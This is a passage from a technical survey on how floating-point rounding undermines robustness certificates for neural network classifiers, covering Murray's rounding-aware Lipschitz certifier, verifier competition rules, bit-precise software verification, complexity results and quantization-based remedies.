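In float32 the radii were only around 10^-8 to 10^-6, whereas the standard radii for these classifiers are between 0.141 and 0.3. Such small radii are expected because the certifier's safety margin comes from L being too large and is therefore proportional to ε, while rounding errors don't shrink with ε. At a small enough radius, the rounding errors are larger than the margin.

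A second search looked for failures at the standard radii by attacking every certified test image, considering only changed images that an ordinary 8-bit image file could store. It found no false certificates for the naturally trained float32 classifiers, but it could have missed some, so the result does not prove that the certificates are true.

Murray then gave every neuron in the last hidden layer a bias of one million for MNIST, three million for Fashion MNIST or four million for CIFAR-10. The output layer's biases cancelled these, and all other biases were zero. In exact arithmetic the large biases don't affect the scores, and L doesn't change because it depends only on the weights. In float32 they cause the layer's outputs to be rounded to multiples of 1/16 for MNIST and 1/4 for the other two. The second search then found 24, 204 and 370 falsely certified test images for the three classifiers,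 all at the standard radii.

These were unmodified test images, whereas Jia and Rinard had to darken theirs until the verifier could barely certify them. The experiment gives no reason to distrust float32 certificates for networks trained in good faith, but it shows that a dishonest supplier can obtain false certificates by changing only the biases.

### Tracking the error from layer to layer

Murray's remedy is to bound how far the deployed network's values can drift from the exact network's. Let D_l be an upper limit on that distance after layer l, valid for every input within ε of x. Both networks receive the same input, so D_0 = 0. Each layer stretches the error it receives and adds some of its own:

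D_l = α_l D_(l−1) + β_l

For a ReLU layer with n inputs, weights W and biases b, the two coefficients are

α_l = ‖W‖ + κ‖|W|‖

β_l = κ‖|W|‖ r_(l−1) + u‖b‖

plus a minute allowance for underflow. Here ‖W‖ is the spectral norm, and |W| is the same matrix with every weight replaced by its absolute value. The absolute values come from the bound on a dot product's rounding error. The factor κ equals (1 + u)^(n+1) − 1. This is the dot-product bound γ_n with one more rounding, for adding the bias. Finally, r_(l−1) is an upper limit on the length of the vector entering the layer in the exact network. It starts at r_0 = ‖x‖ + ε and grows by the rule r_l = ‖W‖ r_(l−1) + ‖b‖.

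In the output layer only the margin matters. If the predicted class and a competitor have weight rows v and w and biases b_v and b_w, rounding changes the margin by at most

E = (‖v − w‖ + κ‖|v| + |w|‖) D + κ‖|v| + |w|‖ r + u(|b_v| + |b_w|)

again with a small allowance for underflow. D and r are the limits for the last hidden layer. The κ terms contain a sum of absolute values because the two scores round independently and their errors may not cancel.

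The certifier only sees the computed margin at x and needs to guarantee the computed margin at every other point x' in the region. Murray gets from one to the other in three steps:

- The exact margin at x is at most E_centre below the computed one.
- The exact margin at x' is at most L × ε below the exact margin at x.
- The computed margin at x' is at most E_ball below the exact one.

Both E_centre and E_ball come from the formula for E. The first uses a radius of zero, and the second uses the full radius ε. The certifier approves x if

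computed margin at x − L × ε − E_centre − E_ball > 0

All of this assumes that nothing overflows, so the certifier has to check each layer for overflow before it computes D_l. It multiplies the length of the layer's longest weight row by r_(l−1) + D_(l−1), which bounds the sum of the absolute values of the terms in any of the layer's dot products. It then multiplies this bound by 1 + γ_n, adds the largest bias and the underflow allowance, and requires the total to stay below the largest number in the format. A similar check covers the largest single product. Each check uses only the error limit from the previous layer, so the reasoning isn't circular.

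#### A two-layer example

Take a float16 network with two inputs, two hidden neurons, two scores and no biases:

h_1 = ReLU(3x_1 + 4x_2), h_2 = ReLU(4x_1 − 3x_2)

s_1 = 0.75h_1 + h_2, s_2 = 0.75h_1 − h_2

At x = (1, 0.75), the hidden values are 6 and 1.75, the scores are 6.25 and 2.75, and the margin is 3.5. The hidden layer's weight matrix has spectral norm 5, or 7 if its entries are replaced by their absolute values. The two output rows differ by (0, 2), a vector of length 2, and their absolute values sum to (1.5, 2), a vector of length 2.5. The Lipschitz constant of the margin is therefore 2 × 5 = 10. For ε = 0.25, the exact network passes the test by 3.5 − 10 × 0.25 = 1.

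In float16, u is 2^-11. With two inputs per layer, κ is (1 + u)^3 − 1, or about 0.001466. The underflow allowances are too small to affect these figures.

| Quantity | At the centre | Over the ball |
|---|---|---|
| r_0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| D_1 = κ × 7 × r_0 | 0.0128 | 0.0154 |
| r_1 = 5 × r_0 | 6.25 | 7.5 |
| E = (2 + 2.5κ) × D_1 + 2.5κ × r_1 | 0.0486 | 0.0583 |

The two errors add up to 0.107, which leaves 0.893 of the margin, so the certifier approves x. The sums don't overflow, because they stay below 10 and float16 goes up to 65,504. The largest radius the certifier could certify falls from 0.35 to about 0.339. In float32, it would fall by little more than a millionth.

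Every operation at x is exact in float16, so the true error at the centre is zero and the 0.0486 is an overestimate. Giving both hidden neurons a bias of 1,000 and cancelling it in the output layer, as in the altered classifiers, leaves the exact margin at x at 3.5 but raises E_centre to about 7.6, so the certifier rejects x at every radius.

### How many certificates remain

Murray ran the certifier on six classifiers in float32. Besides the three image classifiers, there were two for EMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters and digits, and one for HIGGS, a set of particle-physics measurements with two classes. The table gives the percentage of test inputs that it certified:

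| Classifier | Radius | Rounding ignored | Worst-case bounds | With float64 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS, 1,024 neurons per layer | 0.1 | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |

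The last column uses information that is available before deployment. The certifier runs the network at x in both float32 and float64 and measures the distance between the two runs' values in the last hidden layer. The float64 run has rounding errors too, but their worst-case bound is tiny. Adding that bound to the measured distance gives a sound and much smaller error limit at x. On CIFAR-10, this step alone raises the certified share from 18.90 to 30.14 per cent.

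The float64 run also gives the lengths of the vectors between layers. These are usually much shorter than the limits r_l, which assume that every layer stretches its input as far as it can. The certifier can replace each r_l with the sum of the measured length, the float64 error bound and the most that a change of ε in the input could add to the length. This raises the share to 32.95 per cent.

The loss on CIFAR-10 is large because the inputs are long compared with the radius. Rounding errors grow with the length of the vectors that pass through the network, while L × ε grows with the radius. The typical input length, including ε, is 207 times the radius for CIFAR-10 and 35 times for the 62-class EMNIST classifier. On average, the allowance for rounding is slightly larger than L × ε on CIFAR-10, but only 8 per cent of it on EMNIST. The size of the network does not explain the difference,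 because this EMNIST classifier has the same hidden layers and loses only 1.16 points.

CIFAR-10 was already difficult for this method. For 33.4 per cent of the test images, attacks found an image within the radius that the classifier labelled differently, so no sound certifier could certify more than about two thirds of the test images. Another 20.5 per cent had neither a known counterexample nor a certificate, even with rounding ignored, which suggests that L is much too large for this classifier.

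Widening the HIGGS network's layers from 128 to 1,024 neurons also raised the loss from 0.42 to 5.93 points, but with the float64 measurements the loss was at most 1.4 points.

In float64, accounting for rounding did not eliminate any certificates. In float16, the certifier approved no inputs for any classifier, with or without the measurements. This result is weak evidence about float16 networks on accelerators that add in float32, which Murray leaves to future work.

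The new certifier rejected every counterexample from both searches. For the classifiers with altered biases, it also rejected every input at the standard radii, including inputs that may be robust.

#### Computing the norms

The method needs reliable upper bounds on the spectral norms, but simple formulas are too loose. The Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) and a similar formula overestimate the norm of each hidden layer by a factor of 4 to 16, and the product over all layers by a factor of 10,000 or more.

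Tobler and colleagues use Gram iteration, which multiplies a matrix by its own transpose. The spectral norm of the product is the square of the original spectral norm, so the square root of the product's Frobenius norm is also an upper limit on the original spectral norm, and usually a tighter one than the original Frobenius norm. The matrix with rows (3, 4) and (4, 3) has a spectral norm of 7 and a Frobenius norm of 7.071. One round of Gram iteration lowers the upper limit to 7.0007.

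This calculation takes tens of hours for the input layer of the CIFAR-10 network when done in exact fractions. Murray instead does the multiplications in float64 and adds a proven limit on their rounding errors. This takes 19.5 seconds for the whole network and changes the result for each layer by less than one part in ten billion. The certifier then takes 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop.

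### GPUPoly in float32

GPUPoly, the fast version of DeepPoly by Müller and colleagues, also allows for rounding in the network. Murray compared the two programs on the five image classifiers. The figures are percentages of test images that are both certified and correctly classified:

| Classifier | Lipschitz, rounding ignored | Lipschitz, float32 | GPUPoly, rounding ignored | GPUPoly, float32, adapted | GPUPoly, float32, as shipped |
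|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 | 90.46 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 | 0.02 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 52.13 | 0.00 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 | 0.00 |

As shipped, GPUPoly runs its analysis in the same format as the network it certifies. For a float32 network, the analysis also rounds in float32, which widens its bounds at every step. To separate this effect from that of the network's own rounding, Murray changed GPUPoly to run the analysis in float64 but widen every product by float32's unit roundoff. The adapted version is not a sound float32 verifier, because it covers the rounding of additions only to float64 precision and ignores the rounding of the input. These omissions can only raise its scores.

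The two programs also measure distance differently. GPUPoly lets every pixel change independently by up to a fixed amount, whereas the Lipschitz certifier limits the Euclidean distance. Murray set GPUPoly's limit by dividing the Euclidean radius by the square root of the number of input values, which for MNIST turns 0.3 into 0.0107. GPUPoly's region then fits inside the Lipschitz certifier's, so GPUPoly had the easier task.

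But the choice of networks favours the Lipschitz certifier. All five classifiers were trained with a method designed for certification with a global Lipschitz constant. Ordinary training doesn't keep this constant small, and GPUPoly can certify many images on ordinarily trained networks. The table is therefore better evidence about the effect of each program's allowance for rounding than about which program is better overall.

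On CIFAR-10, GPUPoly certifies more than the Lipschitz certifier when both ignore rounding, but far less when both account for it. GPUPoly widens every product in its back-substitution, and this extra width grows with the number of neurons and layers. The Lipschitz certifier only subtracts a single amount from the margin at the end. In float16, even the adapted version of GPUPoly certified nothing.

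### Does the certificate hold for every order of addition?

Szász and colleagues object that the order in which the deployed network adds numbers is unknown. Murray's certificate should also meet this objection, because the γ_n bound holds for every order of addition.

In Szász's example, adding 2^53, 1 and 1 in float64 gives either 2^53 or 2^53 + 2, depending on the order. Treated as a dot product of length three, the sum has an error bound of γ_3 × (2^53 + 2), slightly more than 3, so the permitted range covers both results. With a thousand ones instead of two, the machine's result can be 1,000 too low, and the bound is slightly more than 1,001.

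The same bound protects against networks that react to their environment. For 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 in float32, the dot-product bound is about 6. A certifier that allows for an error of 6 can't approve an input whose class depends on whether this sum is 0 or 1. In float64 the bound is about 10^-8, so the certifier could approve the input. That certificate would be true for float64 but might be false for float32. A certificate therefore has to state the number format, but not the order of summation.

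The certifier also needs to observe the margin at x on only one machine. The argument goes from that computed margin to the exact one, and then to the computed margin at any other point, so the second computation may use a different order of operations. This remains true with the float64 measurements, because E_ball still allows for the worst order.

Murray thus answers the objection about unknown orders, at least for simple networks and at the price of a loose bound. Several other assumptions remain:

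- **Arithmetic.** Every operation must round to nearest in the stated format. A graphics processor that silently switches from float32 to the less precise TF32 format breaks this assumption. Murray names hardware-specific kernels and low-precision accelerators as open problems.
- **Direct sums.** The bound applies to sums of products. It doesn't cover convolutions that the software computes with Winograd's method or a Fourier transform.
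- **Layers.** The certifier handles fully connected ReLU networks. Smooth activations, batch normalisation (a rescaling step between layers) and connections that skip layers all round in places the theory does not cover, though Murray expects each to need only one additional term.
- **Underflow.** The main theorem assumes subnormal numbers. Murray extends it to flush-to-zero at almost no cost in float32. The experiments avoided TensorFlow, which has no supported way to switch flushing off in that format.

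The proof also has gaps. Murray developed the theorems in conversation with ChatGPT and used Claude Code to formalise them in Rocq, a program that checks proofs. The checked version covers only sums whose terms are added in order from first to last. The extensions to other orders, which relies on a standard textbook result, and to flush-to-zero are unchecked. The certifier is about 2,000 lines of Python and has no formal proof, but when it ignores rounding, its results exactly match those of the verified certifier.

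### Other verifiers and their claims about rounding

*Sound Floating-Point Neural Network Verification with MILP* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes another way to cover the network's rounding. Its program, FMIPVerify, extends the approach of MIPVerify and replaces the results of floating-point operations with intervals of real numbers that contain every possible rounded value. A mixed-integer programming solver then searches these intervals for a counterexample. If the solver is correct that none exists, the deployed network has none either. A solver whose own arithmetic rounds away a 1, as in the attack by Zombori and colleagues, could still give a wrong answer.

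Mixed-integer programs are slow to solve. According to Murray, the tests of FMIPVerify used images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels and networks about a tenth the size of those in the tables above. Tools that check the network's program code, as in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), are also limited to small networks.

*Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024) defines the tool's soundness with respect to real arithmetic. PyRAT's outward rounding therefore makes it theoretically sound but not, in general, practically sound. The sound mode runs only on CPUs, and users can switch it off to save time.

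PyRAT's developers also write shorter descriptions for VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural-network verifiers, and these are easier to misread. In *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023), they call PyRAT sound with respect to floating-point computation when it runs on a CPU. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), they claim floating-point soundness without mentioning the CPU, and in the 2026 entry they restore the restriction. The developers' own paper does not define "floating-point soundness" to mean that the certificates cover the deployed network's rounding, but a reader of these descriptions could easily take it that way.

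PyRAT came third in the 2026 competition, on a machine with a graphics processor, which it uses for large networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists thirteen tools, and only PyRAT's description includes a claim of floating-point soundness. The entry for the winner, αβ-CROWN, mentions only that it can run in 32-bit or 64-bit floating point. The entries for Vibecheck, which came second, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, don't mention rounding. Murray classes αβ-CROWN, NeuralSAT and several other entrants as tools that assume real arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations.

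### Judging counterexamples at VNN-COMP 2026

A tool in the competition receives a network and a property and must prove the property or find a counterexample. A correct answer earns 10 points, and a wrong one loses 150. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply an input that demonstrates it. The organisers run the network on that input, so rounding can determine which tool is right.

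In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed the property's limits by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changes the problem, because a property can hold within the original limits and fail within slightly wider ones. One tool could prove the original property while another submitted a counterexample to the relaxed version, and both could count as correct.

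For 2026 they removed the tolerance on inputs, so a counterexample must lie exactly within the specified region. The organisers run the network in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a widely used program for running trained networks, on an ordinary processor. There are two ways to earn full points:

- If the computed output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that claimed to have proved the property loses 150 points.
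- If the output misses a violation by at most 10^-4, the counterexample receives a separate verdict, "correct with tolerance". The tool that found it still gets full points, but the organisers don't penalise tools that gave the opposite answer.

Suppose the smallest exact margin in a region is one millionth, and one tool correctly proves that it is positive. A second tool submits an input for which ONNX Runtime computes a margin of minus one millionth because of rounding. The first tool loses 150 points, even though its proof is correct for the exact network. If ONNX Runtime had computed plus one millionth, both tools would have received full points for contradictory answers.

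Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is a compromise. The reference output is a floating-point result and can differ from the exact network's output. Holding the software fixed makes the verdicts reproducible, but can't establish whether a borderline counterexample is valid in general. The reference is also not quite uniform, because each team chooses one of several types of machine and the organisers use that machine's processor. Schlögl and colleagues found that different processors can produce different outputs from the same software, so a borderline input might receive different verdicts on two of these machines. The tolerance is also fixed at 10^-4, so rounding errors can exceed it in a network with very large scores.

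The new rule applies only to counterexamples. If a tool claims a proof and no competitor finds an input that violates the property, the claim normally stands. Two of the benchmarks can also expose a verifier that issues false proofs. SoundnessBench contains hidden counterexamples that common attack programs tend to miss, and SAT ReLU contains problems whose correct answers were all known in advance. Neither is specifically designed to test for rounding errors.

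## Can the exact arithmetic be verified, or made easier to verify?

Murray's certificate allows for the largest rounding error that could occur, so it rejects some inputs for which the deployed network never makes such an error. Verifiers that follow every rounded operation exactly don't need this allowance, but existing ones struggle with anything larger than a single small layer. The alternative is to change the network's arithmetic so that its sums are the same on every machine.

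### What a network file leaves out

Verifiers usually read a network from a file in ONNX, a common exchange format. The file contains the weights and a list of operations, but not the order of the additions inside each operation. For example, ONNX's documentation defines convolution in one sentence that gives no formula and leaves the choice of method to the software. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) calls the difference between the file's description and the running program the implementation gap.

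Rounding in softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities by taking exponentials, also depends on hidden details. A score of 100 makes float32 overflow, because e^100 is about 2.7 × 10^43. Software can avoid this by subtracting the same constant from every score, which leaves the exact probabilities unchanged but affects the rounding. Only the source code shows whether a program does this. The computed exponential can also vary, because IEEE-754 recommends but does not require correct rounding for such functions, and the mathematical libraries that come with mainstream compilers use different approximations.

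The gap affects counterexamples as well as proofs, because an input that violates a property in the exact network may not violate it in the deployed one. For *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino and colleagues took 208 properties from VNN-COMP for which verifiers had found counterexamples, and translated the networks into float32 programs. For two of the properties, none of the counterexamples still worked.

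Verifying a floating-point network's exact behaviour requires knowing the order of all its operations. Cordeiro and colleagues write that any verification of the network requires this, but an error bound like Murray's can prove that the predicted class is the same for every order.

### Treating the network as a program

Bit-precise verification starts from source code, which specifies the details that ONNX omits. It has three steps:

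- A converter such as onnx2c writes the network as a program in C, with every addition in a definite place.
- The user adds limits on the inputs and an error statement that the program reaches only if the output violates the property.
- A software verifier, a tool for finding mistakes in ordinary programs, searches for an input that reaches the error statement.

Many software verifiers translate the program into a large logical formula. Each float32 number becomes 32 true-or-false variables, and each operation becomes a description of a circuit that computes and rounds the result. A solver then searches for values that satisfy the formula and violate the property being checked. If there are none, the property holds for every float32 input within the limits, with no separate allowance for rounding needed.

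The drawback is the size of the formula. A single float32 multiplication takes thousands of logic gates, and a network performs at least one multiplication per weight. The proof also applies only to that C program, compiled in a way that preserves its arithmetic, so it doesn't cover a graphics processor that runs the same weights but adds in a different order.

### A function that stops increasing

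Rounding can change even the basic shape of a function. SoftSign is an activation function that some networks use as a cheap substitute for the sigmoid:

SoftSign(x) = x / (|x| + 1)

In exact arithmetic it never decreases as x increases. Manino and colleagues give a pair of float32 inputs for which it does:

| Step | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| x | 15 | 15 + 3 × 2^-20 |
| Exact denominator | 16 | 16 + 3 × 2^-20 |
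| Rounded denominator | 16 | 16 + 4 × 2^-20 |
| Exact SoftSign | 0.9375 | 0.93750001 |
| Computed SoftSign | 0.9375 | 0.93749994 |

Float32 numbers just above 16 are 2^-19 apart, so the second denominator lies halfway between two of them, and the rule for ties rounds it up. Dividing by this larger denominator gives slightly less than 0.9375, which the computer rounds to the float32 number just below 0.9375.

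The error is tiny, but it can make a verifier's limits wrong if the verifier assumes that SoftSign never decreases and evaluates it only at the two ends of an interval. For inputs from 14 to 15 + 3 × 2^-20, this gives limits of about 0.93333 and 0.93749994, but the input 15 produces 0.9375, which is above the upper limit. Plain interval arithmetic avoids the mistake if it bounds the addition and the division separately.

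### How well do software verifiers work?

Manino and colleagues built NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 C programs, each with a property known to hold (450 programs) or fail (462). The programs range from single mathematical functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. For functions of one number, the researchers determined whether the property holds by trying every float32 input. They also built networks from logical formulas that they knew to be satisfiable or unsatisfiable.

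They ran eight software verifiers with a limit of 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory per program. On average, the tools gave the correct answer for 11 per cent of the programs and a wrong one for 3 per cent. In the table, a false alarm is a report of a violation that doesn't exist, and a false proof is a failure to report a real violation.

| Verifier | Correct | False alarms | False proofs | No answer |
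|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 | 0 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 | 0 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 0 | 10 | 853 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 | 0 | 864 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

PeSCo's ten false proofs are the most serious errors because they would lead a user to trust an unsafe network. All ten were for networks built from logical formulas. ESBMC looks best among the tools that made no mistakes, though all the researchers help to develop it. They ran the version from a 2024 competition and did not modify it for this test.

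Many of the false alarms involved functions such as the exponential, whose code is in a separate library that the verifier isn't given. When the researchers supplied one library's code, nearly all of CBMC's and Pinaka's wrong answers on the affected programs disappeared, and their number of correct answers barely changed. But CPAChecker and PeSCo, which had given almost no answers for these programs, now gave mostly wrong ones.

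The tools did much worse on larger programs. The average tool gave correct answers for 42 per cent of the single-layer programs, which had at most ten inputs. For four groups of small artificial networks, the figure was between 6 and 10 per cent. For a group of VNN-COMP controllers with two layers of 64 to 256 neurons, it was 3 per cent, and CBMC was the only tool that solved any of them. No tool solved any problem in the other group of VNN-COMP networks.

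Finding a violation was often easier than proving that there was none. In one of the artificial groups, the hidden layers had between 4 and 24 neurons. ESBMC found a violation in every problem it solved that had more than four neurons per layer.

ESBMC's results have improved unevenly across versions. The 2025 version solved 231 of the 912 programs but gave ten wrong answers, while the 2026 version solved 114 and gave no wrong answers. An earlier version had given 295 wrong answers because of a bug in an unrelated part of the tool, which nobody noticed until the first edition of the benchmark appeared.

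### How hard is the problem in theory?

The poor results might reflect immature tools, or the problem might be inherently harder than verifying the exact network. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) studied the second possibility in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*. They consider the problem of deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that satisfies one set of conditions and produces an output that satisfies another. Verifying a property means showing that no input satisfying the first set produces an output that violates the property.

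For the exact network with linear conditions, the problem is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP.

The table gives the results for rounded arithmetic. Linear conditions include limits on individual pixels and comparisons between scores. Bit-level conditions can refer to single bits of a number.

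| Network and number format | Linear conditions | Bit-level conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Weights already stored in the format | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Fractional weights, fixed-point format given separately | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Fractional weights, floating-point format with constant exponent width given separately | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Fractional weights, any floating-point format given separately | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard and in NEXPTIME |

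A fixed-point format stores every number as a whole number times one fixed power of two, so its numbers are evenly spaced. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, even if it needs exponential time. NEXPTIME resembles NP but allows exponentially long proofs. PSPACE-hard means at least as hard as anything in PSPACE, which is only a lower bound, so the exact difficulty in the last row remains open.

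The first row describes a network that is ready to run, for example in float32 or with eight-bit weights. This problem is in NP because, given a suitable input, one can run the rounded network on it and check the output. If the order of addition is unknown, one can write down the order along with the input.

Verification is harder when the number format is specified separately as part of the problem. A million-bit format takes only a few characters to specify, but each number in it is a million bits long. The input that proves a "yes" can therefore be exponentially longer than the problem's description. For fixed-point numbers, Alsmann and colleagues avoid storing the whole input by processing it one bit at a time and remembering only the carries. Floating-point addition must first shift one number to align it with the other. This shift can be enormous if the exponent has many bits, so their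 PSPACE result requires a constant exponent width.

The PSPACE lower bound comes from *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020), which concluded from it that quantized networks, which use low-precision numbers, are harder to verify than idealised ones. Alsmann and colleagues attribute the extra difficulty to the bit-level conditions instead. Their own table suggests a narrower explanation, because these conditions make no difference in the first row and make the problem harder only when combined with a separately specified format.

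They conclude that sound verifiers for quantized networks are feasible "without any asymptotic overhead" compared with existing tools. This is too optimistic as a prediction of running times. Two NP-complete problems can differ greatly in difficulty in practice, because translating one into the other may make it much larger. Verifiers that assume real arithmetic can check the robustness of some networks with more than a million neurons. They benefit because an exact ReLU network is linear wherever no ReLU switches on or off, and linear problems are comparatively easy. Rounding removes this advantage by turning every operation into a step function with a huge number of steps.

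### Integer sums

Jia and Rinard considered using an exact solver in a complete verifier, but the results would apply only to a network that also runs in exact arithmetic, and they knew of no deep-learning library that offered this. Changing the network's arithmetic can make its sums much closer to exact.

Integers are the simplest choice. A computer adds two integers exactly, without rounding, if the result fits in the available bits. Every order of addition therefore gives the same total, provided no partial sum overflows.

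An eight-bit network typically has activations from 0 to 255 and weights from −128 to 127, so each product is at most 32,640 in absolute value. For 3,072 inputs, the number in a CIFAR-10 image, the absolute values of the products add up to at most about 100 million. A signed 32-bit integer can hold values up to about 2.1 billion, so the sum cannot overflow, whatever the order of addition. One such calculation per layer is enough to rule out overflow in the whole network.

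If overflow is possible, the result depends on how the hardware handles it. Signed eight-bit integers range from −128 to 127, so computing 100 + 100 − 100 from left to right overflows at 200. Some hardware wraps around, so 200 becomes −56, and subtracting 100 wraps around again to the correct answer of 100. Other hardware stops at the largest value, so 200 becomes 127 and the final result is 27. Doing the subtraction first gives 100 on both.

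A network that uses exact integer sums can still contain floating-point rounding. Many quantized networks convert each sum back to floating point, multiply it by a scale factor and add a bias before rounding to an integer again. Two machines may compute slightly different intermediate values, which then round to different integers. This could plausibly explain why, in the experiment with two kernels for multiplying eight-bit integers, the same language model wrote different texts. Unless the sums overflowed, the difference must have come from other parts of the calculation. *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, 2019) describes fixed-point networks that avoid these floating-point steps by running entirely on integer hardware.

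### Rounding to a coarse grid

Jia and Rinard proposed a similar remedy that still allows floating-point hardware. Suppose every activation is a multiple of s_0 and every weight a multiple of s_1. Each product is then a multiple of s_0 × s_1, and so is the exact sum of the products. Let E be an upper limit on the error that any implementation can make in this sum. If

s_0 × s_1 > 2E

then the computed sum is always closer to the exact one than to any other multiple of s_0 × s_1. Rounding it to the nearest multiple therefore removes the error completely.

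For example, suppose activations and weights are multiples of 1/8, so sums of their products are multiples of 1/64, or 0.015625. Suppose also that the software computes a convolution with a Fourier transform whose error is at most 0.005. The condition holds because 0.015625 is more than twice 0.005. If the exact sum is 173/64, or 2.703125, one machine might return 2.7012 and another 2.7066. The neighbouring multiples are 2.6875 and 2.71875, so both results round to 173/64.

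The machines can then apply ReLU and round the result to a multiple of 1/8 for the next layer. This second rounding is much coarser, but it is part of the network's definition, and both machines start from the same number. The argument also requires biases to be multiples of 1/64.

E can be a very loose limit, so the method is easier to apply than a certificate that subtracts E from the margin. Ordinary dot products may have no rounding error to correct, because their terms lie on the grid. If no activation or weight in the example exceeds 1, a sum of 3,072 products is at most 196,608 in units of 1/64. Float32 represents every whole number up to 2^24 exactly, so every partial sum is exact in any order. The final rounding is necessary for methods such as Winograd's, whose intermediate values may not lie on the grid.

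The drawback is that the network has to use coarse numbers. Binarized networks are the extreme case, because they restrict weights and activations to two values. Jia and Rinard note that sound and complete verifiers exist for binarized networks. They also note that researchers had studied robust training and verification much less for quantized networks than for ordinary ones.

### A quantized network needs its own proof

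Quantizing a trained network changes the function it computes, so a property can hold for the original network but not the quantized one, or the reverse. For example, a classifier might return class 1 if its input x is above 0.6 and class 0 otherwise, while its quantized version first rounds x to the nearest multiple of 0.25.

For inputs from 0.61 to 0.70, the original always returns class 1. The quantized version rounds 0.61 to 0.5 and returns class 0, but rounds 0.70 to 0.75 and returns class 1, so only the original is robust on this interval. For inputs from 0.58 to 0.62, only the quantized version is robust. It rounds all these inputs to 0.5 and always returns class 0, while the original changes class at 0.6.

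A verifier therefore has to analyse the quantized network itself. An alternative is to choose a precision that doesn't change the predicted class. *Towards Bit Level Dominance Preserving Quantization of Neural Classifiers* (2025) presents a method for searching for the lowest such precision, without trying to keep the scores accurate.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2025), in *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications*, accept that the two networks will sometimes disagree and detect the risky inputs while the quantized network is running. Their program, CoMPAQt, calculates a bound d_c for each class c:

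d_c = the largest margin with which the quantized network chooses c for any input that the original assigns to another class

If the quantized network predicts c with a margin above d_c, the original network must also predict c. If the margin is smaller, the system runs a more precise version with its own bounds, and repeats this until the answer is guaranteed. The guarantee holds for every possible input, whereas a robustness certificate covers only the neighbourhood of one example.

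One of their illustrations shows how a disagreement arises. A neuron computes 0.9x_1 + 0.4x_2 − 0.63, which is exactly 0 for the input (0.7, 0). The four-bit version replaces 0.9 with 14/15 and 0.7 with 11/15, gets about 0.054, and rounds this to 1/15, or about 0.067. The neuron's class then wrongly beats the other class, which has a score of 0.01, by 0.057, so the bound for the neuron's class must be at least 0.057.

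Finding the largest such margin means searching over all inputs to two networks at once. An eight-bit ReLU has 256 possible output levels, and describing it precisely takes ten yes-or-no variables, compared with one for an ordinary ReLU. CoMPAQt reduces the number to one or two by enclosing the steps in a parallelogram or a trapezoid. It also limits how far each neuron can differ from its counterpart in the other network. These shortcuts can make d_c larger than necessary, which causes some needless corrections but, in principle, no wrong answers.

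Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen tested the system on MNIST, two tabular datasets and ACAS-Xu, a set of networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. It guaranteed the original network's classification for every input and reduced computation by a factor of 3.8 on average. A second version uses only low-precision networks and warns the user when it can't guarantee the answer. It agreed with the original network on 99.994 per cent of test inputs and reduced computation by a factor of 4.1.

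CoMPAQt describes the original network with the same equations over real numbers as MIPVerify, so its guarantee concerns the exact network and not the float32 version, despite the word "floating-point" in the paper's title. The mixed-integer solver that computes the bounds can also make rounding errors. An allowance for both sources of error would be small compared with the effect of four-bit or eight-bit quantization, but the guarantee is not strictly practically sound without it.

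### One definition for running and proving

*TorchLean* addresses the implementation gap by using a single formal definition of the network. A user writes the network in Lean, a proof assistant and programming language, and TorchLean turns it into a graph of operations. The programs that run, train and verify the network all use this graph, so no export step can change the network's meaning.

The same graph defines the exact network when it uses real numbers and produces bounds when it uses intervals. It can also use either of two models of float32. One computes each operation in real arithmetic and rounds the result, which is convenient for proofs about error. The other, IEEE32Exec, follows the float32 format bit by bit, including subnormal numbers, infinities and NaN, and can run as a program.

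TorchLean proves that the two float32 models agree for basic arithmetic as long as no infinity, NaN or overflow occurs. It also proves that its float32 intervals contain the exact results of individual operations. It assumes, but does not prove, that the hardware and software running the computation match the formal model. Lean's proof checker cannot inspect the computer's built-in floating-point operations, and it treats GPU code and manufacturers' libraries as external. Users can test whether these match the model.

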